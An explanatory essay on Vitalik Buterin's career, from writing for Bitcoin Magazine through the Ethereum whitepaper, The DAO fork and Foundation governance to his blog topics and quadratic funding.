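# Vitalik Buterin's career and writing, from Bitcoin Magazine and Ethereum to d/acc

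## How did a teenager writing about Bitcoin come to propose Ethereum?

Vitalik Buterin (born 1994) is a Russian-Canadian programmer and essayist. He co-founded Bitcoin Magazine in 2011 and, in late 2013, proposed Ethereum, which became the most valuable blockchain network after Bitcoin. He also speaks publicly about the risks of artificial intelligence. He has given large sums to a group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, and he argues for d/acc, a programme of speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power out. His blockchain work is relevant to the AI debate because blockchain designers try to get strangers to cooperate without trusting anyone to run the system, and much of the debate is about who should control AI.

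### Blockchains, proof of work and smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Someone using the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto launched the first, Bitcoin, in January 2009. Earlier designers of digital money had struggled to establish the order of payments. If someone sends the same 50 bitcoins to two people, only the earlier payment should count, but computers around the world have no built-in way to tell which came first. In *Ethereum White Paper*, Buterin credits Nakamoto with the first credible solution that needs no central operator.

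That solution relies on proof of work. Computers known as miners gather payments into blocks, roughly one every ten minutes, and each block contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the block before it. To add a block, a miner must find a version of it whose hash falls below a target number. Miners can only do this by trial and error, which in 2014 took about 2<sup>64</sup> tries on average. The winner collected 25 new bitcoins. When two versions of the chain compete, the network accepts the one with the most work behind it, so anyone who wants to rewrite an old payment needs more computing power than everyone else combined. Ethereum's developers later adopted an alternative called proof of stake, which replaces the computing power with coins that participants lock up and can lose.

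A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules. Early Days of Ethereum's *Timeline* traces the term to papers Nick Szabo wrote between 1994 and 1996. In an August 2014 interview, which robertkennedy published as *Vitalik Buterin* (2016), Buterin gave the example of five people in five countries who want to run a small non-profit together. They put their money into a contract, any of them may propose a payment, and the program sends it once three of the five approve. They need no bank account or legal entity.

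### Writing for bitcoin

Buterin first heard of Bitcoin from his father in March 2011, when he was seventeen and attending a tiny private school in Toronto. He dismissed it because he thought it had no intrinsic value, but changed his mind when he heard about it again on a podcast about three weeks later. Buying or mining coins did not appeal to him, so he asked on an online forum whether anyone would pay him in bitcoin to write about it, as the editor Nathan Schneider recounts in his introduction to Buterin's essay collection *Proof of Stake* (2022).

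A man who went by Kiba was setting up a blog, Bitcoin Weekly, and offered five bitcoins, then worth $3.75, for each article. Buterin estimated that he earned about $1.50 an hour. In Early Days of Ethereum's *interview with ethereum*, he recalled earning twenty bitcoins and spending eight and a half of them on a T-shirt.

Kiba eventually ran out of bitcoins, and Buterin came up with a scheme that kept the site going for another couple of months. He wrote two articles a week. Kiba posted the first paragraph of each on a forum and held the rest for "ransom" until readers had sent a total of five bitcoins. This raised the wage to five or six dollars an hour. When robertkennedy asked why a reader wouldn't just wait for others to pay, Buterin replied that some people are impatient and will occasionally cover the whole amount. The scheme faced a small public-goods problem, because everyone could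 read an article once it was out, whether or not they had paid.

In September 2011 Mihai Alisie, a Romanian whom Buterin had never met, wrote to ask him to join a new magazine as its first writer. Buterin agreed, and Bitcoin Magazine launched in May 2012, so some sources date its founding to 2011 and others to 2012. Buterin counts himself, Alisie, Matthew Wright and Vladimir Marchenko as the four founders, while some lists add a fifth, Vicente S. The printer shipped five thousand copies to Alisie's house, and at first Alisie posted them to readers one by one. Buterin described himself as the one who would "pump out one thousand word articles every two days", and he did not run the business.

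He wrote about much more than news. The first piece he remembered writing for Bitcoin Weekly was on microtransactions, or very small payments. Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2013) lists two of his Bitcoin Magazine articles as references, one on whether a currency needs intrinsic value (the objection he had raised with his father) and one on how to start a "decentralized autonomous corporation", a company that runs by software rules.

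"Markets, Institutions, and Currencies", an essay from 10 January 2014, is typical of Buterin's writing. He was not yet twenty and was already treating money as a design problem. He wrote that societies have had two ways to get people to do useful work. Markets consist of one-on-one deals that leave both sides better off. Institutions decide from the top what is worth doing and pay for it, so they can fund things that help millions of people a little each, but centralization brings its own risks. Buterin thought currencies might be a third way because of seigniorage, the gap between a currency's market price and what it would be worth if nobody used it as money. Whoever issues the coins captures that gap and could, in principle, spend it on work that no buyer would pay for.

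### Leaving Waterloo

Buterin studied computer science at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, where he also worked as a research assistant to the cryptographer Ian Goldberg. According to popular accounts, he dropped out in 2014 after winning a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant. The university's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin visits Waterloo* gives the same order of events.

Records from the time give an earlier date, 2013, for Buterin's departure from Waterloo. According to the team page in his announcement *Ethereum* (2014), posted on 23 January 2014, Waterloo admitted him in 2012, and in 2013 he decided to leave, travel and work on Bitcoin full time. He gave the same account in interviews that year, and Fortune (2022) also dates his departure to 2013.

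Buterin described these months in more detail to robertkennedy. His programme at Waterloo alternated study with paid work, and in January 2013 he had the idea of doing his placement at Ripple, an American payments company. Its head, Jed McCaleb, agreed within about five minutes, but the visa application went on for two months without success. Meanwhile, his work on the magazine had grown from ten hours a week to about thirty, on top of exams. In May he went to a large Bitcoin conference in San Jose, saw how many people were building things, and soon afterwards decided to do the same full time.

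He expected to be away for twelve months. By August 2014 he was joking that the break would probably last "infinity years". The 2014 date may come from this period, since by then the year off had ended and the fellowship money had arrived. He left university to work on Bitcoin, and the idea for Ethereum came to him about half a year later, while he was travelling.

### The journey of 2013

For the rest of the year Buterin visited people who were building on Bitcoin, reported on them for the magazine and wrote code with some of them. His hosts included libertarians in New Hampshire, expatriates in Zürich and programmers in Tel Aviv, according to Schneider.

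He spent two months at Calafou, a disused factory complex near Barcelona whose residents called it a postcapitalist ecoindustrial colony. He and Alisie worked there on Egora, an online marketplace. Some residents farmed and made their own soap and furniture. Others were radical open-source programmers, including Amir Taaki, who had written his own implementation of the Bitcoin protocol. Taaki's command-line tools partly inspired one that Buterin built. The wider cooperative network had benefited from Enric Duran, an activist who borrowed about €500,000 from banks in 2008, defaulted on purpose and gave the money away.

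Buterin came to Bitcoin with a fairly simple picture of power. He told an interviewer, in remarks Fortune reprinted, that he used to imagine people in big institutions as being like Mr. Burns, the scheming tycoon in *The Simpsons*. By August 2014 he said he scored as moderately libertarian on a quiz but was "not strongly ideological" in practice.

In October 2013 Buterin arrived in Israel and got to know the teams behind colored coins and Mastercoin, two attempts to use the Bitcoin blockchain for more than money. Gavin Wood's specification of the Ethereum protocol, *Ethereum*, traces colored coins to a 2012 proposal by Rosenfeld and Mastercoin to a 2013 proposal by Willett.

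Buterin explained colored coins and Mastercoin in *Ethereum*, an article for his own magazine, with a note at the top that he was the founder of the project it presented. With colored coins, users tag particular bitcoins to represent something else. A gold dealer might declare that each tiny unit of bitcoin it has tagged entitles the holder to a tenth of a gram of gold, and software then tracks those units from owner to owner. Mastercoin's developers stored their own data in Bitcoin transactions. Ordinary Bitcoin software reads transfers of 1 mastercoin and 100,000 mastercoins both as payments of 0.0006 bitcoin, and only Mastercoin's own software reads the added data.

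Buterin disliked how Mastercoin's designers kept adding features one at a time. One feature was for savings wallets, another for gambling, and another for financial contracts, and a user who wanted something else couldn't have it. A typical feature was the contract for difference. Alice and Bob each put in $1,000, and after thirty days Alice gets back her $1,000 plus $100 for every dollar that litecoin, another cryptocurrency, has risen in price. Bob gets the rest. If litecoin is up $3, Alice gets $1,300 and Bob gets $700.

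Buterin noticed that this was only one of endless possible formulas, so he drafted a proposal he called "ultimate scripting", a small programming language in which two parties could write any formula they liked. Both would pay in, and the formula would determine who got what. The simplest case is a bet that pays everything to A if X happens and everything to B otherwise. Buterin (2014) later conceded in *Scalability, Part 3* that the language had tight limits. It allowed only two parties, gave a contract three stages (open, fill and resolve) and had no internal memory.

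The Mastercoin team liked Buterin's proposal but did not take it up, at least not right away. They preferred to move slowly and conservatively. Buterin was increasingly convinced that this was the right direction, so he decided to build it himself.

He wrote on HackerNoon that the idea changed during a long walk through San Francisco in November. Until then, he had treated a contract as a description of terms between two people. He now saw that it could be an account with its own money, code and permanent storage, able to receive and send funds. Such a contract does not need two parties or a final settlement. It can run for as long as the network does, for anyone who sends it a transaction, and the bet between A and B is one of the simpler contracts to write this way.

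### The whitepaper

A whitepaper in this field is part technical specification and part manifesto. Buterin told robertkennedy that he wrote his between 15 and 22 November 2013, though elsewhere he has said it took three weeks. He emailed it to twelve or fifteen people and waited for a cryptographer to tell him why the idea was impossible, but none did. Two weeks later he sent a second version to about thirty people, and through December strangers wrote to ask if they could help.

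Ethereum's *ĐΞV Plan*, a 2014 development plan, records that Buterin at first meant to build on top of Primecoin, an existing cryptocurrency, and release the software by the end of January 2014. He did not think he had the skill to write a peer-to-peer network from scratch, and he avoided Bitcoin because its developers were already angry about projects that put extra data into Bitcoin's blockchain. Once able programmers such as Gavin Wood and Jeffrey Wilcke joined, he switched to an independent chain.

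The switch also had a technical reason. A phone can check a Bitcoin payment without downloading the whole chain, but it can't do this for a currency built on top of another. The chain shows that someone sent 30 tokens, but to confirm that the sender had them, the phone would have to work through every transaction since the token began.

Most people now read a later revision of the whitepaper Buterin wrote in November 2013. A year later, he wrote that the original was gone. The earliest surviving version dates from December 2013, and the widely read revision includes a figure for the size of the Bitcoin blockchain as of April 2014. Ethereum's website still dated the paper to 2013 in July 2021. It now gives 2014 for *A Next-Generation Smart Contract and Decentralized Application Platform* and carries a notice that the paper no longer describes the network as it is. Both dates are defensible,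 since the proposal dates from 2013 and the revised wording from 2014. The account below draws on the revised text unless it names an earlier version.

#### What Bitcoin's scripts could not do

Bitcoin already had a weak form of smart contract. Its ledger records separate coins of various sizes, and a payer spends each coin whole. To pay Bob 11.7 bitcoins, Alice might hand over coins of 6, 4 and 2 and get 0.3 back as change. Each coin has a short script attached, and anyone spending the coin must supply data that satisfies the script. Usually that data is a signature, but a script can also require two signatures out of three.

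Buterin lists four things missing from this scripting language, the first of which is loops. Bitcoin's designers left them out to prevent scripts from running forever, so a programmer who needs 256 rounds of a calculation has to write out all 256. Ethereum's language has loops and is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation.

A Bitcoin script also cannot release part of a coin, only all of it or none. Suppose A wants back exactly $1,000 worth of bitcoin in thirty days, with B taking the rest. In Bitcoin, this requires splitting the money into coins of many sizes and having someone pick the right combination. An Ethereum contract has a balance and can pay any part of it to anyone.

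Bitcoin scripts also can't store information between transactions. A coin is either spent or unspent, so a script can't enforce an agreement with several stages, or even a daily withdrawal limit, which requires a record of how much has been withdrawn that day. Ethereum contracts have storage that lasts from one transaction to the next.

Finally, Bitcoin scripts cannot read data from the blockchain itself, such as the hash of the previous block. Buterin considered this a serious handicap, particularly for gambling, because these data can provide random numbers. Ethereum's contracts can read these data.

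His magazine article makes the general case by comparing blockchains to the web. Early web pages only displayed text. When people wanted to submit forms, the designers added a feature for that. Then browsers got JavaScript, a full programming language, and other people used it to build things its inventors had not planned for, such as Gmail and Facebook. Buterin compared colored coins to the forms feature and wanted Ethereum to do for blockchains what JavaScript had done for browsers.

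#### Why every step costs money

Allowing loops brings back a danger that Bitcoin's designers had avoided. Every full node runs every contract's code, so a single endless loop could freeze them all, and there is no general way to determine in advance whether a program will stop. Buterin proposed charging a fee for each step of computation. A runaway program then halts when its funds run out, and an attacker has to pay for any computation they waste.

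In the December 2013 version of the proposal, the fees for running a contract came out of the contract's own balance. Each step took a small amount, and the program stopped wherever it was when the money ran out. Strangers could have drained a contract this way by calling it repeatedly, so the first sixteen steps of each call were free. That was enough for the contract to check whether the caller had paid and to quit if not.

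Wood and Buterin later replaced this with "gas". The sender of a transaction now buys an allowance of computing steps up front and gets a refund for any left over. If the gas runs out, the network undoes everything the transaction did but keeps the fee. This prevented attacks that depended on stopping a contract halfway through.

#### A name registry in two lines

Namecoin's developers had launched an entire blockchain in 2010 so that people could register names, first come, first served. In the whitepaper Buterin does the core of it as follows:

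```
if !contract.storage[msg.data[0]]:
    contract.storage[msg.data[0]] = msg.data[1]
```

A user sends the contract a key and a value. The first line checks whether the storage slot for that key is empty. If it is, the second line writes the value there. If someone has already claimed the slot, nothing happens. The code has no instruction for changing or deleting an entry, so a registration is permanent.

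Buterin works through an example transaction in which the sender attaches 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), buys 2,000 units of gas at 0.001 ether per unit, and sends the data 2 and "CHARLIE".

1. The network takes 2 ether from the sender for the gas.
2. The transaction is 170 bytes long, at 5 gas a byte, which uses 850 gas and leaves 1,150.
3. The 10 ether moves to the contract's account.
4. The code finds slot 2 empty and writes CHARLIE into it. This takes 187 gas and leaves 963.
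5. The sender gets 0.963 ether back.

The registration therefore cost 1.037 ether in fees. If the sender had bought only 1,000 gas, the code would have run out of gas partway through. The 10 ether would have returned to the sender, slot 2 would have stayed empty, and the miner would have kept the 1 ether fee.

The same registry took five lines of code in the January 2014 announcement. The program first checked that the caller had sent enough ether to cover the work, because under the old scheme the contract would otherwise have paid for it. Buterin could drop that check once senders paid for their own gas.

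## How did Ethereum become a working network, and what has Buterin's role been?

Buterin announced Ethereum online on 23 January 2014 and presented it that weekend at a Bitcoin conference in Miami. He listed things people might build with it in the announcement, including crop insurance, peer-to-peer gambling and savings wallets with withdrawal limits. Nathan Schneider, in his introduction to Buterin's essays, describes a similar list in the Miami talk, which ended with a reference to Skynet, the artificial intelligence in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers. Buterin meant it as a joke and kept repeating it, though Schneider also takes it as a warning.

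### The founders

The announcement named a core team of four (Buterin, Mihai Alisie, Anthony Di Iorio and Charles Hoskinson) and eighteen other contributors. Later accounts usually list eight founders.

| Founder | Main work on Ethereum in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | Whitepaper, protocol design and research |
| Mihai Alisie | Setting up the Swiss organisation |
| Anthony Di Iorio | Early funding and a workspace in Toronto |
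| Charles Hoskinson | Chief executive for a few months |
| Gavin Wood | C++ software and the formal specification |
| Jeffrey Wilcke | Software in the Go language |
| Joseph Lubin | Early funding, finance and operations |
| Amir Chetrit | Business development |

Wood did more than anyone except Buterin to shape the protocol. In Buterin's first specification, when one contract called another, the second did not start until the first had finished, so the first couldn't get a price from the second, for example, and act on it. In Wood's software, the second contract ran immediately and then returned control to the first. Buterin recalled on HackerNoon that Wood did this without realising the specification worked differently. Both men preferred Wood's version and kept it. Together they also introduced gas and made plans for logs, which are records that a contract writes as it runs, so that a phone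 can detect a payment without replaying the whole chain.

Buterin had been designing Ethereum as programmable money, and he also gives Wood much of the credit for the shift to a general-purpose computing platform. Wood saw this platform as one part of a "Web 3" that would also have its own messaging and file storage.

### A company or a non-profit

By spring 2014 the founders disagreed about what kind of organisation to build. Several of Buterin's older, more experienced colleagues wanted a for-profit company, which could have raised money from investors and paid them a return. Buterin wanted a non-profit foundation, so that no owner would have a financial reason to steer a network that everyone should be able to trust.

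In June the founders met at a house in Zug, Switzerland, and left it largely to Buterin, then twenty, to decide who would stay. Hoskinson and Chetrit left, and the project went ahead as a non-profit. The Ethereum Foundation was established in Switzerland the following month, and Lubin built his own company, ConsenSys, alongside it. Schneider says the project "was not charity", and the founders could still get rich because they would own ether.

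Buterin won a Thiel Fellowship in June 2014. The investor Peter Thiel had set up the programme for young people who wanted to build things, and it paid each fellow $100,000 over two years. Fellows had to skip university or leave it, and Buterin had left in 2013.

### The ether sale and the launch

Buterin announced in January that a sale of ether would open on 1 February. Legal questions and the quarrel over the project's structure delayed it until 22 July 2014, and it ran until 2 September. One bitcoin bought 2,000 ether for the first two weeks, after which the rate fell gradually to 1,337. Buyers paid about 31,500 bitcoins, then worth more than $18 million, for about 60 million ether, or roughly 31 cents per ether.

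The founders also allotted almost 12 million ether that nobody paid for, half to people who had worked on the project before the sale and half to the Foundation. This was about a sixth of the initial 72 million coins, which critics call "premined" because they existed before the network opened.

The developers then needed most of a year to finish the software. They hired outside auditors in early 2015 and ran a public test network called Olympic for four months. In the first two months they found many bugs, and computers on the network sometimes disagreed about the state of the ledger. The developers also had to decide how much computation to allow in each block. They had watched Bitcoin's developers get stuck in a long argument over block size, and no formula they tried was safe from manipulation, so they let miners vote on the limit.

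Ethereum went live on 30 July 2015. On the same day, Tual introduced Ming Chan as the Foundation's director and a board of four, with Buterin as its president (*Announcing the New Foundation Board and Executive Director*, 2015).

### Two tests of his authority

Ethereum's first test came within a year of its launch, with The DAO, a smart contract that worked like an investment fund. People sent it ether and voted on which projects to back. By the end of May 2016 it held about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million and about 14% of all ether at the time.

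On 17 June a thief began to drain The DAO. Its code paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's recorded balance. The thief withdrew to a contract that triggered the same withdrawal again each time it received money, and took about 3.6 million ether this way, then worth around $50 million. The attack depended on Wood's change to how contracts call one another. Under Buterin's original design, The DAO would have updated the balance before the thief's contract could run.

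The DAO's own rules kept the thief from spending the ether for about a month. Buterin publicly proposed a software change to freeze the ether, but researchers found that attackers could use the change to clog the network. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the chain unless everyone adopts it. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favoured a fork, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On 20 July 2016 the fork moved The DAO's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

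Buterin supported the fork, and most miners, exchanges and users followed. Some refused, arguing that a ledger people can rewrite after a theft offers little advantage over a bank. They kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic, which still runs. Neither Buterin nor the Foundation could stop them, but the name "Ethereum" and most of the money stayed with the chain he supported.

Buterin was discussing a move to proof of stake before Ethereum launched, but the change took more than seven years from the launch to complete. Developers started a separate proof-of-stake chain on 1 December 2020 and joined the main network to it on 15 September 2022, in an upgrade called the Merge. Since then, people who want to help run the network have had to lock up at least 32 ether. The upgrade cut Ethereum's electricity use by more than 99.9%. Miners lost all their income from Ethereum, and few users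 joined those who tried to keep a proof-of-work version running.

Buterin supported both the fork after the theft, which took five weeks, and the Merge, which took years. His support helped decide Ethereum's direction but could not speed up the engineering.

### The case that Ethereum has a ruler

Péter Szilágyi, who led development of Geth, Ethereum's most widely used software, made this complaint in a 2024 letter to the Foundation's leaders. He published the letter in October 2025, as The Block reported in *Former Ethereum Foundation developer questions Buterin's influence, sparking debate* (2025). Szilágyi argued that projects in Ethereum succeed or fail according to Buterin's opinions, attention and investments, which gives Buterin "complete indirect control", in the words BeInCrypto quoted. He also thought that a small circle around Buterin shaped the whole system. But he respected Buterin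 and did not accuse him of seeking power.

Buterin's formal power at the Ethereum Foundation is unclear. Laura Shin, a journalist who wrote a history of Ethereum, has asked for years how many votes he has on its board. According to Protos' *The Ethereum Foundation won't disclose Vitalik Buterin's voting power*, the Swiss lawyer and board member Patrick Storchenegger told her in 2020 that Buterin had three. On a board of four, that would let him tie the other three members combined. Buterin has at times said he has only one vote. In April 2025 the Foundation still would not tell Shin the number.

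A few months earlier, after a year in which ether had done worse than other cryptocurrencies, investors and developers had turned on the Foundation, according to McGrath's *Ethereum, beset by infighting, sags behind other tokens in a bull market* (2025). Many wanted its director, Aya Miyaguchi, to resign, and some proposed replacing her with Danny Ryan, the researcher who had overseen the Merge. Buterin responded bluntly, calling some of the attacks on her "pure evil", according to The Block's *You are making my job harder* (2025). He also wrote, in a post that CryptoPotato reproduced in *Ethereum Foundation Dissent Dampens ETH Price as Vitalik Asserts Authority*, "The person deciding the new EF leadership team is me." He said this would remain so until the Foundation had a "proper board", although it had already had a board for almost ten years.

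Other critics object to the founders' share of ether. In 2018 the economist Nouriel Roubini accused Buterin and Lubin of stealing three quarters of all ether through the premine. The figures don't support him, because the public sale accounted for five sixths of the coins at launch. Buterin replied that he had never held more than about 0.9% of all ether. But buyers in the sale did not have to identify themselves, so nobody outside the project can say how much more the founders bought. Even a small share became a fortune, because by May 2026 ether traded at about $2,100, nearly 7,000 times the average price in the sale. Buterin still had almost 90% of his wealth in ether then.

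### How Buterin answers

Buterin argues that nobody can make people run a particular version of the software. In "Notes on Blockchain Governance" (2017), he treated governance mainly as a way for people to coordinate on the same choice. He opposed letting coin-holders decide upgrades by binding vote, because few of them vote, the rich have most of the say, and voters can be bribed. He preferred to weigh several signals, including the published roadmap, agreement among developers, votes by coin-holders and users, and established norms.

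He took this further in "The Most Important Scarce Resource Is Legitimacy" (2021), which defines legitimacy as a pattern in which people go along with an outcome because they expect everyone else to do so too. His main example was Steem, a social network that ran on a blockchain. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, and with it a large stock of coins that gave him voting power. Many users did not accept his control, so they copied the blockchain without his coins and moved to the copy.

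This is a good answer to the claim that Buterin can give orders, but a weaker one to Szilágyi, because it describes how someone could have great influence without formal power. If developers expect everyone else to follow Buterin's roadmap, each has a reason to follow it too.

He has also responded by changing the Foundation. In *Welcoming a new EF leadership structure* (2025), the Ethereum Foundation named Hsiao-Wei Wang and Tomasz Stańczak joint executive directors from 17 March 2025, and Miyaguchi became its president. A year later the Ethereum Foundation (2026) published a Mandate, a kind of constitution for itself, in which it wrote "We are NOT the Boss" and stated that it cannot force a hard fork. The Foundation wants Ethereum to pass a "walkaway test", meaning that the network would keep working and developing if the Foundation and all of today's core developers disappeared. It counts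 a decline in its own relative influence as success.

Buterin discussed his role at the Ethereum Foundation in a May 2026 note, which ChainCatcher published in translation as *Vitalik talks about the future of the Ethereum Foundation* (2026). He wrote that he had no special powers on the board and hoped his influence in the organisation would keep shrinking. He pointed out that the Foundation held only about 0.16% of all ether, while the central foundations of other blockchains often hold 10% to 50% of their coins. He wanted it to spend what it had on work that nobody else would do.

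He also wanted the Foundation to be more stubborn about its principles. He compared it with Google, which he thought had partly lost its early idealism. He said that if he could, he would go back to about 2008 and give Richard Stallman, the uncompromising free-software campaigner, a permanent veto over some of Google's key policies. The wish is slightly odd given that Buterin is trying to give up power, but he was thinking of one company among many, and he wants the Foundation to be one organisation among many too.

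The cuts followed in June 2026, when the Foundation parted with 54 people, roughly 20% of its staff (Ethereum Foundation, *The EF's new structure*, 2026). In July the security specialist known as pcaversaccio joined Miyaguchi, Storchenegger and Buterin on the board, where the Ethereum Foundation (2026) lists Buterin simply as "Founder". Buterin may remain as influential as he was before the Foundation shrank, because Szilágyi's complaint was about how closely people follow him, which changes to the board can do little to change.

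### What he does now

Buterin's main job in Ethereum today is to work out and explain where the technology should go. He began 2026 by calling for Ethereum to deliver on its original promise of a "world computer", as Roberts reported in *Ethereum has long talked a big game* (2026). In a May note, he argued that Ethereum would end up mediocre if it tried to beat other blockchains on speed. He wanted it to stand out for resisting censorship, protecting privacy and having software that developers can prove is free of bugs.

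His fullest plan is "The cryptographic world computer", an essay from 27 September 2026. In it he covers a set of upgrades called Lean Ethereum, which he expects to replace almost every major part of the protocol over several years. According to The Block's *It's really not just a blockchain anymore* (2026), he thinks that Hegota, an upgrade planned for 2027, will probably be the last "normal" one. After that, he expects three kinds of work to dominate:

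- Recursive STARKs, which are short mathematical proofs that a computer has done a calculation correctly. One proof can cover many others, so a computer can check a large batch of work without redoing it.
- Automated formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification. In an interview on 4 November, Buterin said AI could speed up the upgrade work, as EconoTimes reported in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work*.
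- Protection against quantum computers, which could break the signatures that Ethereum accounts now use.

Buterin projects that by 2030 the network will add a block every 4 to 8 seconds, compared with 12 today. Finality, the point after which nobody can reverse a payment without losing a huge amount of locked-up ether, would take 8 to 32 seconds instead of about 15 minutes.

The core developers, not Buterin, decide when any of this happens. In November 2026 they delayed Glamsterdam, the upgrade due before Hegota. Van der Wijden explained in *EIP-8037/EIP-8038 Glamsterdam* (2026) that the security firm ChainSecurity had found a few existing projects that the new gas rules would leave open to attack.

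## How much of his writing turned to public goods, longevity and AI?

The posts on Buterin's website, vitalik.eth.limo, show only a limited shift from blockchains towards public goods, longevity and the dangers of AI. Posts about public goods peaked in 2020, longevity has never had a post of its own, and AI became a regular subject only in 2025, when it took up about one known post in six. Most of the rest are about Ethereum and cryptography. Popular accounts often say that his writing has moved to these newer subjects, but that description fits his donations much better.

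### Counting the posts

A snapshot of the site's index lists 103 posts from December 2016 to November 2023. The table assigns each post a topic based on its title, except for "My techno-optimism", the last post on the list, which counts as an AI post because AI risk is one of its main subjects. The figures from 2024 onwards are minimums, and those for 2026 cover only a few posts.

| Year | Posts | Public-goods funding | Longevity | AI |
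|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 to 2018 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 (to November) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 (partial) | 26 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 (partial) | 18 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 (partial) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In his 2024 post on AI, which has little to do with extinction, Buterin sorts the ways of combining AI with blockchains into four kinds. *I've read all of Vitalik's 2024 posts so you don't have to* summarises them: AI can take part in a market or game, help users understand one, act as its judge, or be the thing the participants are trying to build. Most of Buterin's other posts that year were technical, including a six-part series on the future of the Ethereum protocol.

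In 2025 he wrote a follow-up on d/acc, a post on combining AI with human judgement, and a reply to *AI 2027*, a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, shared the reply on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin also explained that year why Ethereum's base layer needed more capacity, in a post he recommended during *vitalik ama on tako*. In October, according to Blockchain.News' *VitalikButerin Flash News List*, he published a tutorial on GKR, a method of mathematical proof.

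The four posts from 2026 are equally mixed in subject. One is the essay on the "cryptographic world computer". Buterin announced another, of about ten thousand words, in a message that moomoo reposted. It covers obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes how he runs AI models privately, and *Digital minimalism* (2026) describes the 100 days he spent with his phone in airplane mode.

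Titles are a rough guide to content. Buterin wrote "Ask security questions" (February 2024) because AI can now fake a friend's voice or face, though the title suggests advice about passwords. He suggests asking the supposed friend about a shared experience, such as what you ate at your last dinner together. The post on the private AI setup counts as an AI post but is largely about security. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026) records a reading group working through two 2025 posts that fit none of the columns because they range over political theory and the physical world.

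The count also leaves out what he published elsewhere. In 2016 he wrote an essay on Medium urging blockchain designers and researchers of existential risk to learn from each other, which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum later reposted. He was writing about AI risk seven years before the first example in the table. In 2026 he revealed that he had published a fairly important Ethereum document under another name, and challenged people to find it. He had drafted it in Chinese in 2024, translated it with an AI model running on his own computer, and fixed the mistakes by hand. Someone still used AI to identify it from the way he explained the mathematics.

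A fuller count could start from the public repository where Buterin keeps the text of his posts. It would have to find many more AI posts to change the result for 2024. It could easily change the result for 2026, because four posts are too few to show a trend.

### How quadratic funding works

The nine posts on public goods between 2019 and 2022 are mostly about how markets tend to underfund public goods because people benefit whether or not they pay. A piece of free software might be worth $10 a year to each of a million people, but none of them has much reason to pay for it, since one person's $10 makes almost no difference and everyone gets the software anyway.

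Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, proposed a way for a government or philanthropist to top up small donations, now known as quadratic funding. If people give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, the project receives:

```
F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + ... + √cₙ)²
```

The donors supply part of this and a matching fund supplies the rest. The result depends heavily on how many people give:

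| Donations | Calculation | Project receives | Paid by the matching fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | (√100)² | $100 | $0 |
| 4 people give $25 each | (4 × √25)² | $400 | $300 |
| 100 people give $1 each | (100 × √1)² | $10,000 | $9,900 |

Each of the three groups gave $100. A lone donor gets no match because a project's only beneficiary should be willing to pay its full cost. A hundred donors are evidence that the project helps many people, each of whom gave less than the project was worth to the group.

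The square roots give each donor the right incentive. In the last example, if one donor gives slightly more, the project gains about $100 for each extra dollar. That donor will keep giving until another dollar in the project's hands is worth just one cent to her. If all 100 donors do the same, the last dollar the project receives is worth one dollar to them in total, which is just enough to justify spending it. Economists would call this the best possible level of funding. The result assumes that donors know what the project is worth to them, that they don't coordinate, and that someone else supplies the matching money.

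In practice that money runs out. If the formula calls for $1 million and the fund has $100,000, the organisers usually pay each project a tenth of its match. Popular projects still get more, but the total falls below the ideal level.

### What happened on Gitcoin

The main testing ground was Gitcoin, a platform where people donate to open-source projects. Buterin reviewed many of its early matching rounds on his site. The third round, in 2019, had a matching fund of $100,000. For the fourth, the organisers split the money into $125,000 for technology and $75,000 for media.

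Buterin thought the technology results were broadly sensible. The media results were more awkward, because one of the most successful recipients was a Twitter account. People who post about Ethereum help their readers and can't easily charge them, but they can ask their large audiences for donations, so the formula may reward fame as much as usefulness. Buterin didn't think this justified abandoning the method. He also looked at whether projects could rely on their income from one round to the next, which matters to anyone who wants to do the work full time.

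During the pandemic, Gitcoin's fifth round added a section for public health. The rounds kept growing, and by 2021 Buterin was writing about how Gitcoin could reach beyond Ethereum. He still favoured small changes to the formula over a redesign. ChainCatcher's *Green Pill Radio* (2022) summarises an April 2022 interview in which he was cautious about letting people vote against projects, a feature he considered contentious.

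In a talk that year, recorded in Protocol Labs' *Transcription*, Buterin said that funding public goods helps people trust a blockchain, since they rely on its open code and clear documentation. One of his 2021 posts looks at another method, reviewing a round in which Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, paid $1 million to projects that had already proved useful, on the idea that people find it easier to agree on what has helped than on what will. In his 2022 post on the subject, he suggests giving priority to projects that could earn their own money only by doing a lot of harm, for example by putting useful research behind a paywall.

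### The collusion problem

Quadratic funding is easy to cheat. Someone with $100 can open a hundred accounts, give $1 from each to their own project and collect $10,000. They can also do this without fake accounts by paying real people to take part. Cheating is profitable because the method favors projects with many small donors, which is also what makes it attractive.

Buterin generalized this point in "On Collusion" (2019). A system that gives small participants extra weight gives everyone a reason to pose as many small participants, or to pay real ones for their support. An ordinary market doesn't have this problem, because a hundred people with $1 each can buy as much as one person with $100.

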